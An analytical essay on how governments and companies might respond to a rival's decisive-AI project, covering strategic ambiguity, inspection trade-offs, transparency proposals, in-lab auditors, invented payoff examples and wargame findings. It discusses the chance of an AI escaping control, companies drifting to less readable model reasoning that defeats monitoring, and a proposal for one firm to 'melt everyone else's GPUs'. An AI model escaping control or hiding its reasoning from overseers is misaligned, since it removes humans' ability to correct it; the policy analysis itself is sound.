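*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that decides whether to build advanced weapons and whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power then decides whether to attack. A hawkish big power attacks whatever the inspectors find, and a dovish one never attacks. An opportunistic one attacks a country it knows to be unarmed, but leaves an armed country alone unless it has special reason to fear that country.

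An example with invented numbers shows how ambiguity can reduce arming. Suppose that 20% of big powers are hawks, 50% are opportunists and 30% are doves, and that a small power loses 10 if it is attacked while unarmed and 6 if it is attacked while armed. With inspections, hawks and opportunists both attack an unarmed small power, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Only hawks attack an armed one, so its expected loss is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Weapons therefore reduce the expected loss by 5.8, and a small power that can build them for 3 will do so.

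Without inspections, opportunists cannot tell which countries are armed. Suppose they gain 2 by attacking an unarmed country and lose 4 by attacking an armed one. They hold back if more than a third of small powers are armed. Only hawks then attack, so weapons are worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to a small power. If 40% of small powers can build weapons for less than that, they will, and the other 60% can stay unarmed without opportunists attacking them. Inspections would raise the share of small powers that arm from 40% to 100%.

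An armed country also has a reason to conceal its weapons. A few small powers in the model are "crazy", meaning that they might, for example, give their weapons to terrorists. These powers have the most to gain from displaying weapons if it works, so a country that displays them looks dangerous enough to be worth attacking.

In the model, the rivals who demand inspections are opportunists, who fall between doves and hawks. Doves and hawks don't need to know what the small power has, because a dove won't attack in any case and a hawk will. Both want the small power to stay unarmed, so both send it a conciliatory message. Such a message can therefore reassure the small power only if hawks are rare compared with doves.

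Ambiguity doesn't always help the big power. If weapons are so expensive that small powers wouldn't build them even under inspection, ambiguity only hides useful information. If weapons are very cheap, small powers probably build them anyway, and some opportunists would rather know which small powers have failed. Ambiguity can also hurt the small power, because some opportunists will attack an armed country that they would have left alone if they had known it was armed.

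Israel has long benefited from neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein tried something similar without having the weapons. He rejected a suggestion that Iraq remove all doubt about whether it had them, because he thought his enemies would then attack, and the United States invaded anyway in 2003. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with two enemies, one that would attack if the country were weak and one that would strike first if it were becoming strong. In the model, whether ambiguity works depends on how hawkish each enemy is and how good its intelligence is. Iraq arguably faced both kinds of enemy, with Iran as the first and the United States as the second.

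This kind of deterrence works poorly for an unfinished AI. The weapons in the model help their owner as soon as it has them, but an AI still in training provides no protection. Baliga and Sjöström note that a country that has completed only some of the steps may be vulnerable to a pre-emptive attack, and an AI project is in that position until it finishes. Doubt about the AI's strength also does not deter a state that mainly fears the AI will escape.

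### When others assume the worst

If outsiders know that a project exists but not what it is for, they have to guess. In the earlier example of worst-case estimates, q rose from 0.2 to 0.5 and H from 37 to 88. To a potential attacker, an attack with an even chance of halving q is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 37 = 1.85 with the first estimates and 0.5 × 0.25 × 88 = 11 with the second. The owner of an opaque project can therefore provoke an attack that the real project would not justify.

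Keeping a project closed becomes more dangerous as AI improves, because the possibilities outsiders cannot rule out become more serious. Few governments feared a chatbot company with a closed laboratory in 2023, but by 2026 the same company might be months from automating its own research, and only its staff would know. Whether revealing its progress would calm a race depends on how close the race is and how decisive a lead would be.

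Opacity is probably still tolerable between companies in the same country, because a rival can sue or poach staff but has no army, and the police will protect the laboratory.

### What a project can open

An owner doesn't have to publish everything to reassure others. Bostrom treats openness as several separate scales and reaches different conclusions about them.

Openness about goals is probably good for everyone, because it lets outsiders object to a plan before the owner carries it out. A published charter is easier to believe if outsiders can compare it with the instructions and training data that shape the model.

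Bostrom also thinks openness about safety work is good, since it helps whichever project finishes first. He is less sure about openness about capabilities. Publishing test results warns the public of what is coming, but it can also make competitors hurry.

Sharing code and scientific ideas is the form of openness with the most mixed effects. It makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI, but it also narrows the gaps between competitors. Bostrom's main worry is that the race could become so close that any competitor who pauses to add a safety measure would lose.

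Once a project publishes its model's weights, it can never take them back, and anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A transparent project can instead let inspectors test the model on the project's own computers.

Openness helps with hiring. Bostrom notes that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputation, and that this probably matters most to talented young researchers. Safety practices can also attract recruits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei saying that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice once a few candidates gave them that reason. Mowshowitz likes this effect but suspects that some candidates mention the practice only to fit in.

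Investors have more reason to object, because a company finds it harder to profit from a method that its competitors can read about. It can still earn something by being first, or by owning the data centres that everyone needs in order to use the method.

### Why inspections can be dangerous

Inspectors who can tell whether a project is safe will usually learn other things too. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main reason countries so seldom agree to limit their weapons. In its model, inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information than keep the agreement (the security requirement).

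Suppose two countries agree to limit AI training. The first would gain 20 by breaking the limit undetected but lose 30 if inspectors caught it, so it will comply if the chance of being caught is above 40%. Without inspections, the second country would lose 5 by attacking the first. Each percentage point added to the chance of detection requires access that makes an attack 0.1 more rewarding, so above 50% the second country would rather attack. Inspections with a 40–50% chance of catching a violation therefore deter cheating without making an attack worthwhile.

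If each percentage point made an attack 0.2 more rewarding, the upper limit would fall to 25%, and no level of inspection would work. The agreement would also fail if AI became so valuable that the gain from secret cheating rose from 20 to 70, because inspectors would then need more than a 70% chance of catching it.

If inspections revealed only cheating, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting cheating was. The two sides could make inspections more thorough until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

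Coe and Vaynman test the idea on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own. Iraq's resistance to inspections also fits, because Iraq believed the United States would use the findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

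The trade-off is harsher when the forbidden activity is small, quick to carry out or similar to civilian work, because inspectors have to look more closely. AI is a hard case in this respect because an unauthorised training run looks much like a permitted one. The trade-off is milder when the inspected site holds few other secrets and belongs to a civilian company in a country with a free press. The leading American laboratories meet part of this condition, but their data centres also contain model weights, customers' data and sometimes military work.

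A developer can ease the problem by giving some audiences more detail than others. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers describe their security publicly only in outline and give the details to a government agency on request. This works when everyone trusts the agency, but a foreign rival will not. The more selective audits Brundage wants would help more, once they exist. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that political uncertainty after a change of leader or during unrest can also enable arms control, according to New Books Network's page on the book.

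### The AI Futures Project's Transparency Plan

In 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China that would make AI research much more open than it is at any leading company today. Its central idea is total research transparency, which would let the public see nearly all the code, experiments and training runs of the leading projects, but not the model weights.

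The plan separates data centres that only run approved models for customers from those that train new models and run experiments. In the training centres, American and Chinese monitors would record what happened. They would keep the weights and some of the training data in a database that no person could read directly. Everything else could go into public records on request. Anyone could also buy computing time in these training centres and study a model while the company was still training it.

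The plan would make the weights harder to steal by limiting outgoing data to about a megabyte a second. At that speed, a thief using the whole connection would need nearly 12 days to copy out a one-terabyte model. The limit alone would not stop a patient thief, but the plan would also publish a copy of all outgoing data, so the thief would have to disguise the weights as something else.

The AI Futures Project's strongest argument for openness is that it would weaken companies' incentive to make their models' reasoning harder to read. Many researchers want AI models to keep reasoning in readable text so that people can look for signs of bad intentions. But each company has reason to explore less readable methods, because it fears that a competitor will find one that works better. If everybody could see and copy such a method, it would bring no lasting advantage, and a company that avoided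 it could check that others were avoiding it too. Openness would also make it harder to train a model with hidden loyalty to its owner or a government.

The plan also considers closing research sites to the public while letting American and Chinese auditors work inside. A stricter version would stop researchers and auditors from leaving or sending information out. The plan estimates that about 67% of advances in algorithms would leak under total transparency, 47% with auditors and redacted reports, and 14% under the strictest version. These are very rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts. Leaks would help secret projects, but the plan's greater concern is bad regulation by officials who hear only from the companies.

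They admit that companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests of whether their models misbehave. Leading companies would also dislike giving up their methods, and much of the American government would dislike giving them to China.

Plan A depends on both countries taking part. An outside party that adopted total transparency alone would give its rival most of its methods and learn nothing in return. The plan would also slow the development of new methods, so that fewer secrets could leak. Without an agreement, that slowdown would put the open project further behind.

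METR's Ajeya Cotra supports the idea because of METR's experience assessing companies without it. For an earlier report on the risk of losing control, METR had to explain in advance why each piece of information mattered. It could ask whether a company had a particular worrying design, but it couldn't simply ask for a detailed account of how the company trained its models. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few METR staff could discuss them. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the plans.

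Cotra still thinks total transparency would be very hard to achieve, since it would give away valuable company secrets and much of America's lead. She thinks a more limited system based on independent auditors is more likely, and she especially wants more auditors inside companies.

### Auditors inside the laboratory

Anthropic offered something close to this on September 12, 2026, as the first step of the slowdown that Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), the company promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" so that they could check whether it followed its own safety measures, report incidents and examine models during training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei hopes companies will find it easier to agree on common standards if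 permanent evaluators can verify them.

OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same kind of access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

Permanent access would fix some of the problems Cotra described. Evaluators who see the daily work can notice things that nobody thought to ask about, and the company cannot tidy up before they arrive because they are always there. But it matters who chooses and pays the evaluators, and whether the company can cut material from what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's report. Giving evaluators an employee's access also means there are more people whom a foreign spy service could try to recruit.

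This arrangement handles the trade-off between transparency and security by using inspectors who have no wish to attack. For the same reason, it will reassure Americans more than it reassures anyone in Beijing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. A foreign government that suspects the company will probably also suspect auditors from the same country, and would want to send its own.

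With evaluators inside, Anthropic is somewhere between opaque and transparent. It would count as transparent if the evaluators could see enough to judge its progress, safety and goals, and could publish their judgement even if the company disliked it.

### When each kind of project is best

Secrecy is best for a project that others would attack or copy as soon as they knew about it, that the owner can hide until it is finished, and whose mistakes would do little harm to outsiders. A tool that finds flaws in the owner's own networks might qualify. A decisive AI project does not, because its size makes it hard to hide and a mistake could harm everyone.

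Opacity is best for an owner with valuable methods and no enemy frightened enough to use force. Most companies have been in this position so far. Opacity may also suit a weak state that fears an opportunist, if the state already has some working AI to defend itself with. Opacity becomes a poor choice once outsiders start to believe the project could soon be decisive.

Transparency is the best choice when others would attack out of fear rather than to exploit a weakness, and when inspectors can check the project without learning how to attack it. It is also easier for an owner that doesn't need to win, such as a country that wants its own model so that nobody can cut off its access. That country has fewer secrets to lose and more to gain if others believe its aims are modest.

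An owner can open a closed project later, but it cannot take back what it has published. It can publish its goals and safety work first, let auditors test its strongest models, and share its methods only under an agreement that also binds its rivals. But it has to open the project before the AI is finished, because inspectors who arrive afterwards may no longer be able to change anything.

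## Comparing the responses, with a worked example

An outside party that can open its own project in stages still has to decide whether to start one. The table compares the three kinds of project with the other responses.

| | Best when | Needs | How it fails | Can the outside party undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignoring** | The rival will probably not finish, or its success would do little harm | Regular checks on whether the danger has grown | The outside party notices the danger too late | Yes, while other responses still work |
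| **Defence** | The main danger is a rival that keeps control of its AI | Money, time and good AI tools | It does little against an escaped AI and can look like preparation for an attack | Mostly, though the money is gone |
| **Force** | It would do little damage to the outside party, and the rival could not rebuild | Accurate intelligence and a way to limit retaliation | The rival hides its work, hurries or fights back | Sanctions yes, a strike no |
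| **Conquest** | The rival is a company on the outside party's own territory | Legal or military power, and staff who will stay | War, the loss of key researchers, or an AI that escapes its new owner | Rarely |
| **Secret project** | Others would attack or copy it, and a mistake would do little harm | Loyal staff and a patient source of money | Discovery, spies, or an error that no outsider could catch | The owner can reveal it, but others will remember the deception |
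| **Public but opaque project** | The owner has valuable methods and no frightened enemy with an army | Money and chips | Outsiders assume the worst and hurry or attack | Yes, by opening it |
| **Transparent project** | Others would attack out of fear, and inspections would not help them do it | Inspectors whom the rival trusts | The rival copies the methods and finishes first | No, because the owner cannot take back what it has published |

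The last column matters most to an outside party that is unsure of its estimates, because it can correct a mistake only if it can reverse the response. Defence is a fairly safe first step in this respect, and a military strike is a poor one.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The rival has an even chance of finishing a decisive AI (q = 0.5), and a finished AI has a 20% chance of escaping (r = 0.2). The outside party loses 40 (L) if the rival wins and keeps control, and 100 (C) if the AI escapes. The expected harm from a finished AI (H) is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 52.

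If the outside party starts its own project, the chance that somebody finishes rises from 50% to 70%. Any such project costs 5 and would bring 40 if it won, and an attack on it would do 20 in damage. A secret project is the fastest in this example because nobody hurries to match it, but it is the most likely to lose control of its AI. An opaque project is the most likely to be attacked, because others know it exists but can't tell what it is for.

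| Response | Assumptions | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Ignoring** | None | −26 |
| **Defence** | Costs 3 and prevents half of L | −21 |
| **Force** | Costs 20, with a 60% chance of lowering q to 30% | −39.8 |
| **Conquest** | Costs 60, with a 20% chance of gaining control worth 10 | −78.8 |
| **Secret project** | 50% chance of finishing first, 35% chance of escape, 10% chance of attack | −31.5 |
| **Opaque project** | 40% chance of finishing first, 30% chance of escape, 30% chance of attack | −35.9 |
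| **Transparent project** | 40% chance of finishing first, 20% chance of escape, 10% chance of attack | −25.5 |

Every payoff is negative, so the outside party is choosing the smallest loss. Defence is best because it prevents an expected loss of 8 and adds a loss of 3. Force is worse than doing nothing because it prevents only 6.2 and adds 20, and conquest is worse still. The transparent project is better than ignoring the rival by only half a point, which is far too little to rely on when the inputs are guesses.

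Defence is the best response here, but it isn't dominant. If the rival abandons its project, ignoring it has a payoff of zero, while defence wastes 3, and force and conquest waste much more. The outside party's own project has a 40% chance of finishing, but even the transparent version has a payoff of −2.2, because the risk of escape offsets most of the gain from winning. Ignoring is therefore the best response to a rival that gives up, but defence is better than ignoring if the rival continues, so no response is dominant.

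A defence that pays for itself by stopping ordinary attackers comes closest to being the best response in every case. It is never worse than ignoring the rival, but another response can still be better than both.

### What changes the ranking

Changing the right assumption can make any response the sole best option, except a secret project, which can at most tie for best.

| Change to the example | Best response | Payoff |
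|---|---|---|
| None | Defence | −21 |
| The rival has only a 15% chance of finishing | Ignoring | −7.8 |
| Force costs 2 and has a 90% chance of lowering q to 10% | Force | −9.3 |
| The rival is a company at home, so conquest costs 6 and has a 90% chance of success | Conquest | 0.4 |
| A transparent project has a 60% chance of finishing first | Transparent project | −16.5 |
| Openness makes no AI safer, so r is 20% for every project | Defence and a secret project tie | −21 |
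| In addition, an opaque project is as fast as a secret one, and nobody attacks it | Opaque project | −19 |

Ignoring the project is better than defence when q is below about 19%, because defence costs 3 and would prevent less harm than that.

Force becomes the best response when the attacker loses little by it and the effect lasts. Such an attack cuts the rival's average chance of finishing from 50% to 14% and, unlike defence, also reduces the danger from an escaped AI. Neither change is enough alone. If the more effective attack still took 20 off the attacker's payoff, that payoff would be −27.3, which is worse than ignoring the rival. The original attack would have a payoff of −19.8 even if the attacker lost nothing by launching it, barely better than defence. Few leading AI projects are as easy to stop permanently as the Syrian reactor destroyed in 2007.

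A transparent project is better than defence once its chance of finishing first is above 50%. Those odds are hard to reach for a project that shares some of its methods, so a transparent project mostly suits a party that is already ahead.

Whether a secret or a transparent project does better depends heavily on whether openness makes an AI safer. In the original example, the secret project has a 35% chance of losing control and the transparent one has a 20% chance. If both chances are 20%, the secret project's payoff rises by 10.5, and its better chance of finishing first puts it ahead. The transparent project stays ahead only if the secret one's chance of losing control is above about 26%, so outside scientists would have to lower the risk by six or seven percentage points. That is a modest reduction to expect from thousands of extra researchers, but nobody can show that they would achieve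 it, because nobody can reliably calculate the risk r.

The opaque project's payoff overtakes the secret project's when people know the opaque project exists but are too cautious to attack it. This advantage is easily lost, because even a 10% chance of attack would bring the opaque project's payoff back to −21, and an unfinished AI gives its owner little power to deter an attack.

### Combining responses, and in what order

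Defence improves most other responses. Adding it to the transparent project raises the payoff from −25.5 to −21.8, because the outside party loses less if the rival wins anyway. Adding it to the original attack raises the payoff from −39.8 to −36.7. But defence helps less when another response has already removed most of the danger. If force carries only a small penalty and its effects last, adding defence lowers the payoff from −9.3 to −10.

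The transparent project with defence, at −21.8, is still slightly worse than defence alone. An outside party that already has defences should add a transparent project only if the project's chance of finishing first is above about 42%.

The order of responses matters because some make others harder. A government that has bombed a laboratory will struggle to persuade its owner to admit inspectors. Iran, for example, restricted inspections after the strikes of June 2025. Offering an agreement first leaves force available as a penalty for breaking it. A secret project can also ruin negotiations if the rival discovers it while both sides are promising openness.

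Waiting is also risky, because force, conquest and competition may all stop working as the rival advances. If a few months of talks lower the cheap attack's chance of success from 90% to 70%, its payoff falls from −9.3 to −13.4. A government with an effective attack available therefore has a reason to cut negotiations short, which gives a rival that knows this reason to distrust the talks.

In the original example, the outside party loses little by talking first, because force was a bad option anyway. It can immediately start on the defences that take longest to put in place, offer terms while that work continues, and set a deadline for deciding whether to build its own AI.

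### A superpower, a middle power and a company

A superpower's best response depends on where the rival is. If the rival is a company on the superpower's own territory, a takeover is the best response in the example, even if the government then shuts the project down and gains nothing from the AI, which gives a payoff of −8.6. If the government continues the work but the best researchers leave, the AI may be more likely to escape. If the project still has a 50% chance of finishing, a takeover becomes worse than defence once the chance of escape is above about 48%.

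The superpower cannot conquer another nuclear power, and attacking one could start a much larger war. Its remaining options are defence, negotiation, and running its own project if it has a good chance of winning. It also has to remember that the other country sees it as the rival.

A middle power is much less likely to win a race. Suppose its project has a 5% chance of finishing first, nobody attacks it, and it is too small to change q or r. The country's payoff is −29.4, so it would do better to ignore the rival. A smaller project could still be worthwhile as defence. If it costs 2 and prevents a fifth of L by reducing the country's dependence on foreign AI, it saves 3.2.

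France has taken roughly this approach. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron asked the United States at the G7 summit in June to share its strongest AI models, days after an American order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's. He also called for closer cooperation between security agencies and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. Canada is investing $1.6 billion in a Canadian AI company, Cohere, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, told the G7 leaders that democracies should aim to produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable.

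A company cannot lawfully use force and can conquer a competitor only by buying it. But it has a stronger reason to compete than a country does, because it already has many competitors. Suppose q is 0.7 and r is 0.3 whether or not the company enters. If nobody would attack its project, it needs only a 13% chance of finishing first to justify spending 5.

A company that won might have options it lacks today. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Only governments can attempt force on that scale now, and governments that took the idea seriously would have a strong reason to stop the company before it could act.

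### What players did in Intelligence Rising

Some evidence about what people might choose comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would change the world as much as farming or the steam engine did. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe almost 200 hours of play in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play large technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policies and divides up its research effort without seeing the others' choices, and it can keep either choice secret. A facilitator decides what happens, and dice help settle whether a finished AI is safe.

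Players spied on each other constantly, and theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Governments often tried to nationalise their companies or partner with them late in the game. Attacks on chip supplies slowed AI progress but did not stop it, much as real attacks have mostly delayed nuclear programmes.

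Teams agreed to slow down or to build the AI jointly in only a few games, and at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually broke the agreement. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy its AI a chance to delay for safety. No team accepted, although many players knew and cared about the risks.

Games tended to go better when governments coordinated early, or when players paused development before reaching the most advanced AI. The facilitators also came to favour agreements that let each side keep its own form of government no matter who finishes first. These agreements would lower L. If L fell from 40 to 10 in the worked example, an attack certain to end the rival's project would be worth 14 instead of 26, so the losing side would have less reason to strike.

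This is weak evidence about what governments would do. The findings are the recollections of three facilitators who also helped design the game and write the paper. They filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, including those who played Chinese leaders. The rules rewarded winning. After teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it wanted to cheat, which may have encouraged cheating.

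The players' interest in AI safety probably made them more careful than real leaders would be, but they also had less reason for caution because only a game was at stake. It is hard to say which effect was stronger.

Early trials of the game were discouraging for middle powers. Teams with no advanced AI research and no authority over anyone else's had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome.

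### Agreeing with the rival or joining it

An outside party can attempt any of the five responses without the rival's consent. The rival in DanArmak's original example had refused both inspection and help, which ruled out reaching an agreement with it or joining it. A real rival might accept inspection or help, so the list leaves out some responses that are possible when both parties are willing.

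An agreement before deployment would cover more than a bargain over the five responses, because the two sides would also decide what the finished AI may do.

It would need a rule that nobody deploys a decisive AI before proving that it does what its builders intend. Most governments should be able to accept this rule, since an escaped AI would harm them all. They would still have to agree on what counts as proof.

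They would also need to agree on how to use the AI, which is harder. Few governments would object to medical research or cleaner energy, and almost none would accept an AI that imposed another country's ideology. Many uses fall between these extremes. Research in fundamental physics, for example, could lead to new energy sources or new weapons. Even an AI meant to prevent global catastrophes might have to watch other countries and interfere in their affairs.

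Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would take its time to work out what it values before making irreversible choices. An agreement before deployment would require a much shorter reflection first, to settle only what the AI may do in the meantime.

The commitment problem remains, because whoever has the AI could later ignore the agreement. Technical locks might help. Some nuclear weapons have permissive action links, which prevent anyone from arming them without the right code. A similar lock on a data centre could require approval from both countries before a large computation starts. The countries could also build the AI together, as they built the International Space Station, so that each had its own people inside the project. Nobody yet knows whether such measures would be enough.

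Suppose an agreement lowers r to 5% and L to 10, and monitoring it takes 2 off the outside party's payoff. If the agreement holds, that payoff is about −9.3, as good as the lasting attack with small losses for the attacker. If the rival breaks it, the payoff is −28. The agreement is better than defence alone if it has more than a 37% chance of holding. If the outside party also keeps its defences, the chance needs to be only 15%, because it loses less if the rival cheats. Defence can make it easier to trust a rival, as long as the rival doesn't mistake it for preparation for an attack.

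Joining the rival requires more trust. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and help it instead if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The charter said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Suppose an outside party gives up its own work and helps a rival. This raises the rival's chance of finishing to 70%, but without a race the chance of escape falls to 10%. The outside party's payoff is −13.3 if the rival shares the benefits as promised, which lowers L to 10, and −32.2 if the rival keeps everything. Joining is better than defence only if the rival is more than about 59% likely to keep its word.

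OpenAI never had to act on the clause, which left the details to later agreements. OpenAI would presumably have decided for itself whether a competitor was careful enough. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for such a project. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts suggest that some company may now be close to meeting the condition that would have triggered the clause.

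Altman had explained part of OpenAI's new thinking on his blog earlier that month. He compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and argued for sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes this has less reason to help one project finish first. But OpenAI made its original promise because of the danger of a race, and sharing the technology widely doesn't remove that danger.

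### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

The 2012 LessWrong commenters also disagreed about whether rational projects would cooperate at all. The commenter who had proposed a common pledge defended it with a small model of two teams.

Each team can cooperate, by pledging to build an AI for everyone, or compete, by trying to build one that serves only itself. Let S be the value to a team of an AI that serves it alone, E the value of one that serves everyone, and O the value of one that serves only the other team. S is the highest and O the lowest. Let A be the team's chance of finishing first if the two work separately and B the other team's chance, both measured as shares of the chance they would have together. Both teams cooperating is better for a team than both competing when

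**E > AS + BO.**

A team also has no reason to betray a partner that cooperates when

**E > AS / (1 − B).**

Suppose S is 100, O is 10, and A and B are both 0.4. If an AI that serves everyone is worth less than 44 to each team, the teams have no reason to cooperate. If it is worth between 44 and 67, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67, each team prefers to cooperate if the other does.

Even in this last case, where the commenter thought cooperation was obviously correct, a team that expects the other to compete does better by competing too. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, and each side needs a reason to expect the other to cooperate.

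The result also depends on competition being wasteful. In the example, A and B add up to 0.8, so competing teams together have a lower chance of success than a joint project. If A and B added up to 1, each team would always gain by betraying a cooperative partner. A deal is also harder to reach when the teams are unequal. If A is 0.7 for the stronger team and 0.1 for the weaker one, the stronger team wants a deal only if the shared AI is worth more than 71 to it, while the weaker team would accept a value above 17.

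The commenter also argued that the builders should all cooperate even if they were in a true prisoner's dilemma. Anyone able to build such an AI should notice that the other builders face the same choice and reason in the same way. If one of them decides to attack, they all will, and everybody loses. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had made a similar argument, and Yudkowsky had developed a decision theory that supports it when the players are similar enough.

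How similar the two teams must be depends on the payoffs. Suppose the shared AI is worth 60 and a joint project would be certain to succeed. A team gets 60 if both cooperate, 44 if both compete, 64 if it betrays a cooperative partner, and 28 if its partner betrays it. A team that treats its own choice as evidence of the other's should cooperate if it thinks they are more than 69% likely to choose alike. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning, because choosing to cooperate does not cause the other team to do so.

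The sceptic in the exchange answered that the projects would not be alike enough. Each project wants an AI that obeys that project, so they want different outcomes, and none can be sure what the others stand to gain. The sceptic added that the race would last for years and have many participants, and that a team could join one alliance, learn its secrets and sell them to another. The commenter who favoured the pledge eventually conceded that ranking the outcomes was not enough to show that cooperation was rational, because that also depended on how much better one outcome was than another.

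The sceptic has the stronger case about governments. An American president has little reason to think that China's leaders will make the same choice merely because both sides are intelligent. Two laboratories whose founders once worked together might have more reason to expect the same choice from each other, but they could also just ask to inspect each other's work.

### What the Paris Call committed its signatories to

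The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is an example of what some of these parties will promise. On November 9, 2026, Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, mostly by video. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the declaration. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, but not Google or Meta.

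The United States and China did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* also lists Britain and Japan as participants but not signatories, while Global News says Japan endorsed the text.

The signatories promised to develop a common way to assess AI risks, including loss of control, and to put non-sensitive results in a public database. They also promised to warn one another about serious incidents. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) adds that developers agreed to admit qualified independent experts and to set up ways to shut down their systems. Governments plan to give whistleblowers secure channels and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

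These measures could improve an outside party's estimates of q and r, and the ability to shut down a system might prevent some accidents. But the declaration is not binding, and no signatory promised to delay a project or to limit how it would use a decisive AI. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

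OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the closest competitors, so it matters that they signed the same text. But both had already promised outside evaluators broad access in September, so signing required little more of them. Most of the governments that signed have no leading AI project and gave up very little, so their signatures are poor evidence that a country with a large lead would accept real limits.

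That September, twenty countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, had made a more ambitious proposal. They asked members of the United Nations to explore a new international institution that would set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when AI reached certain levels of capability (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Such a meeting would be a natural time to negotiate an agreement before deployment. On the day of the request, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Without American or Chinese participation, the institution would have no authority over the leading projects.
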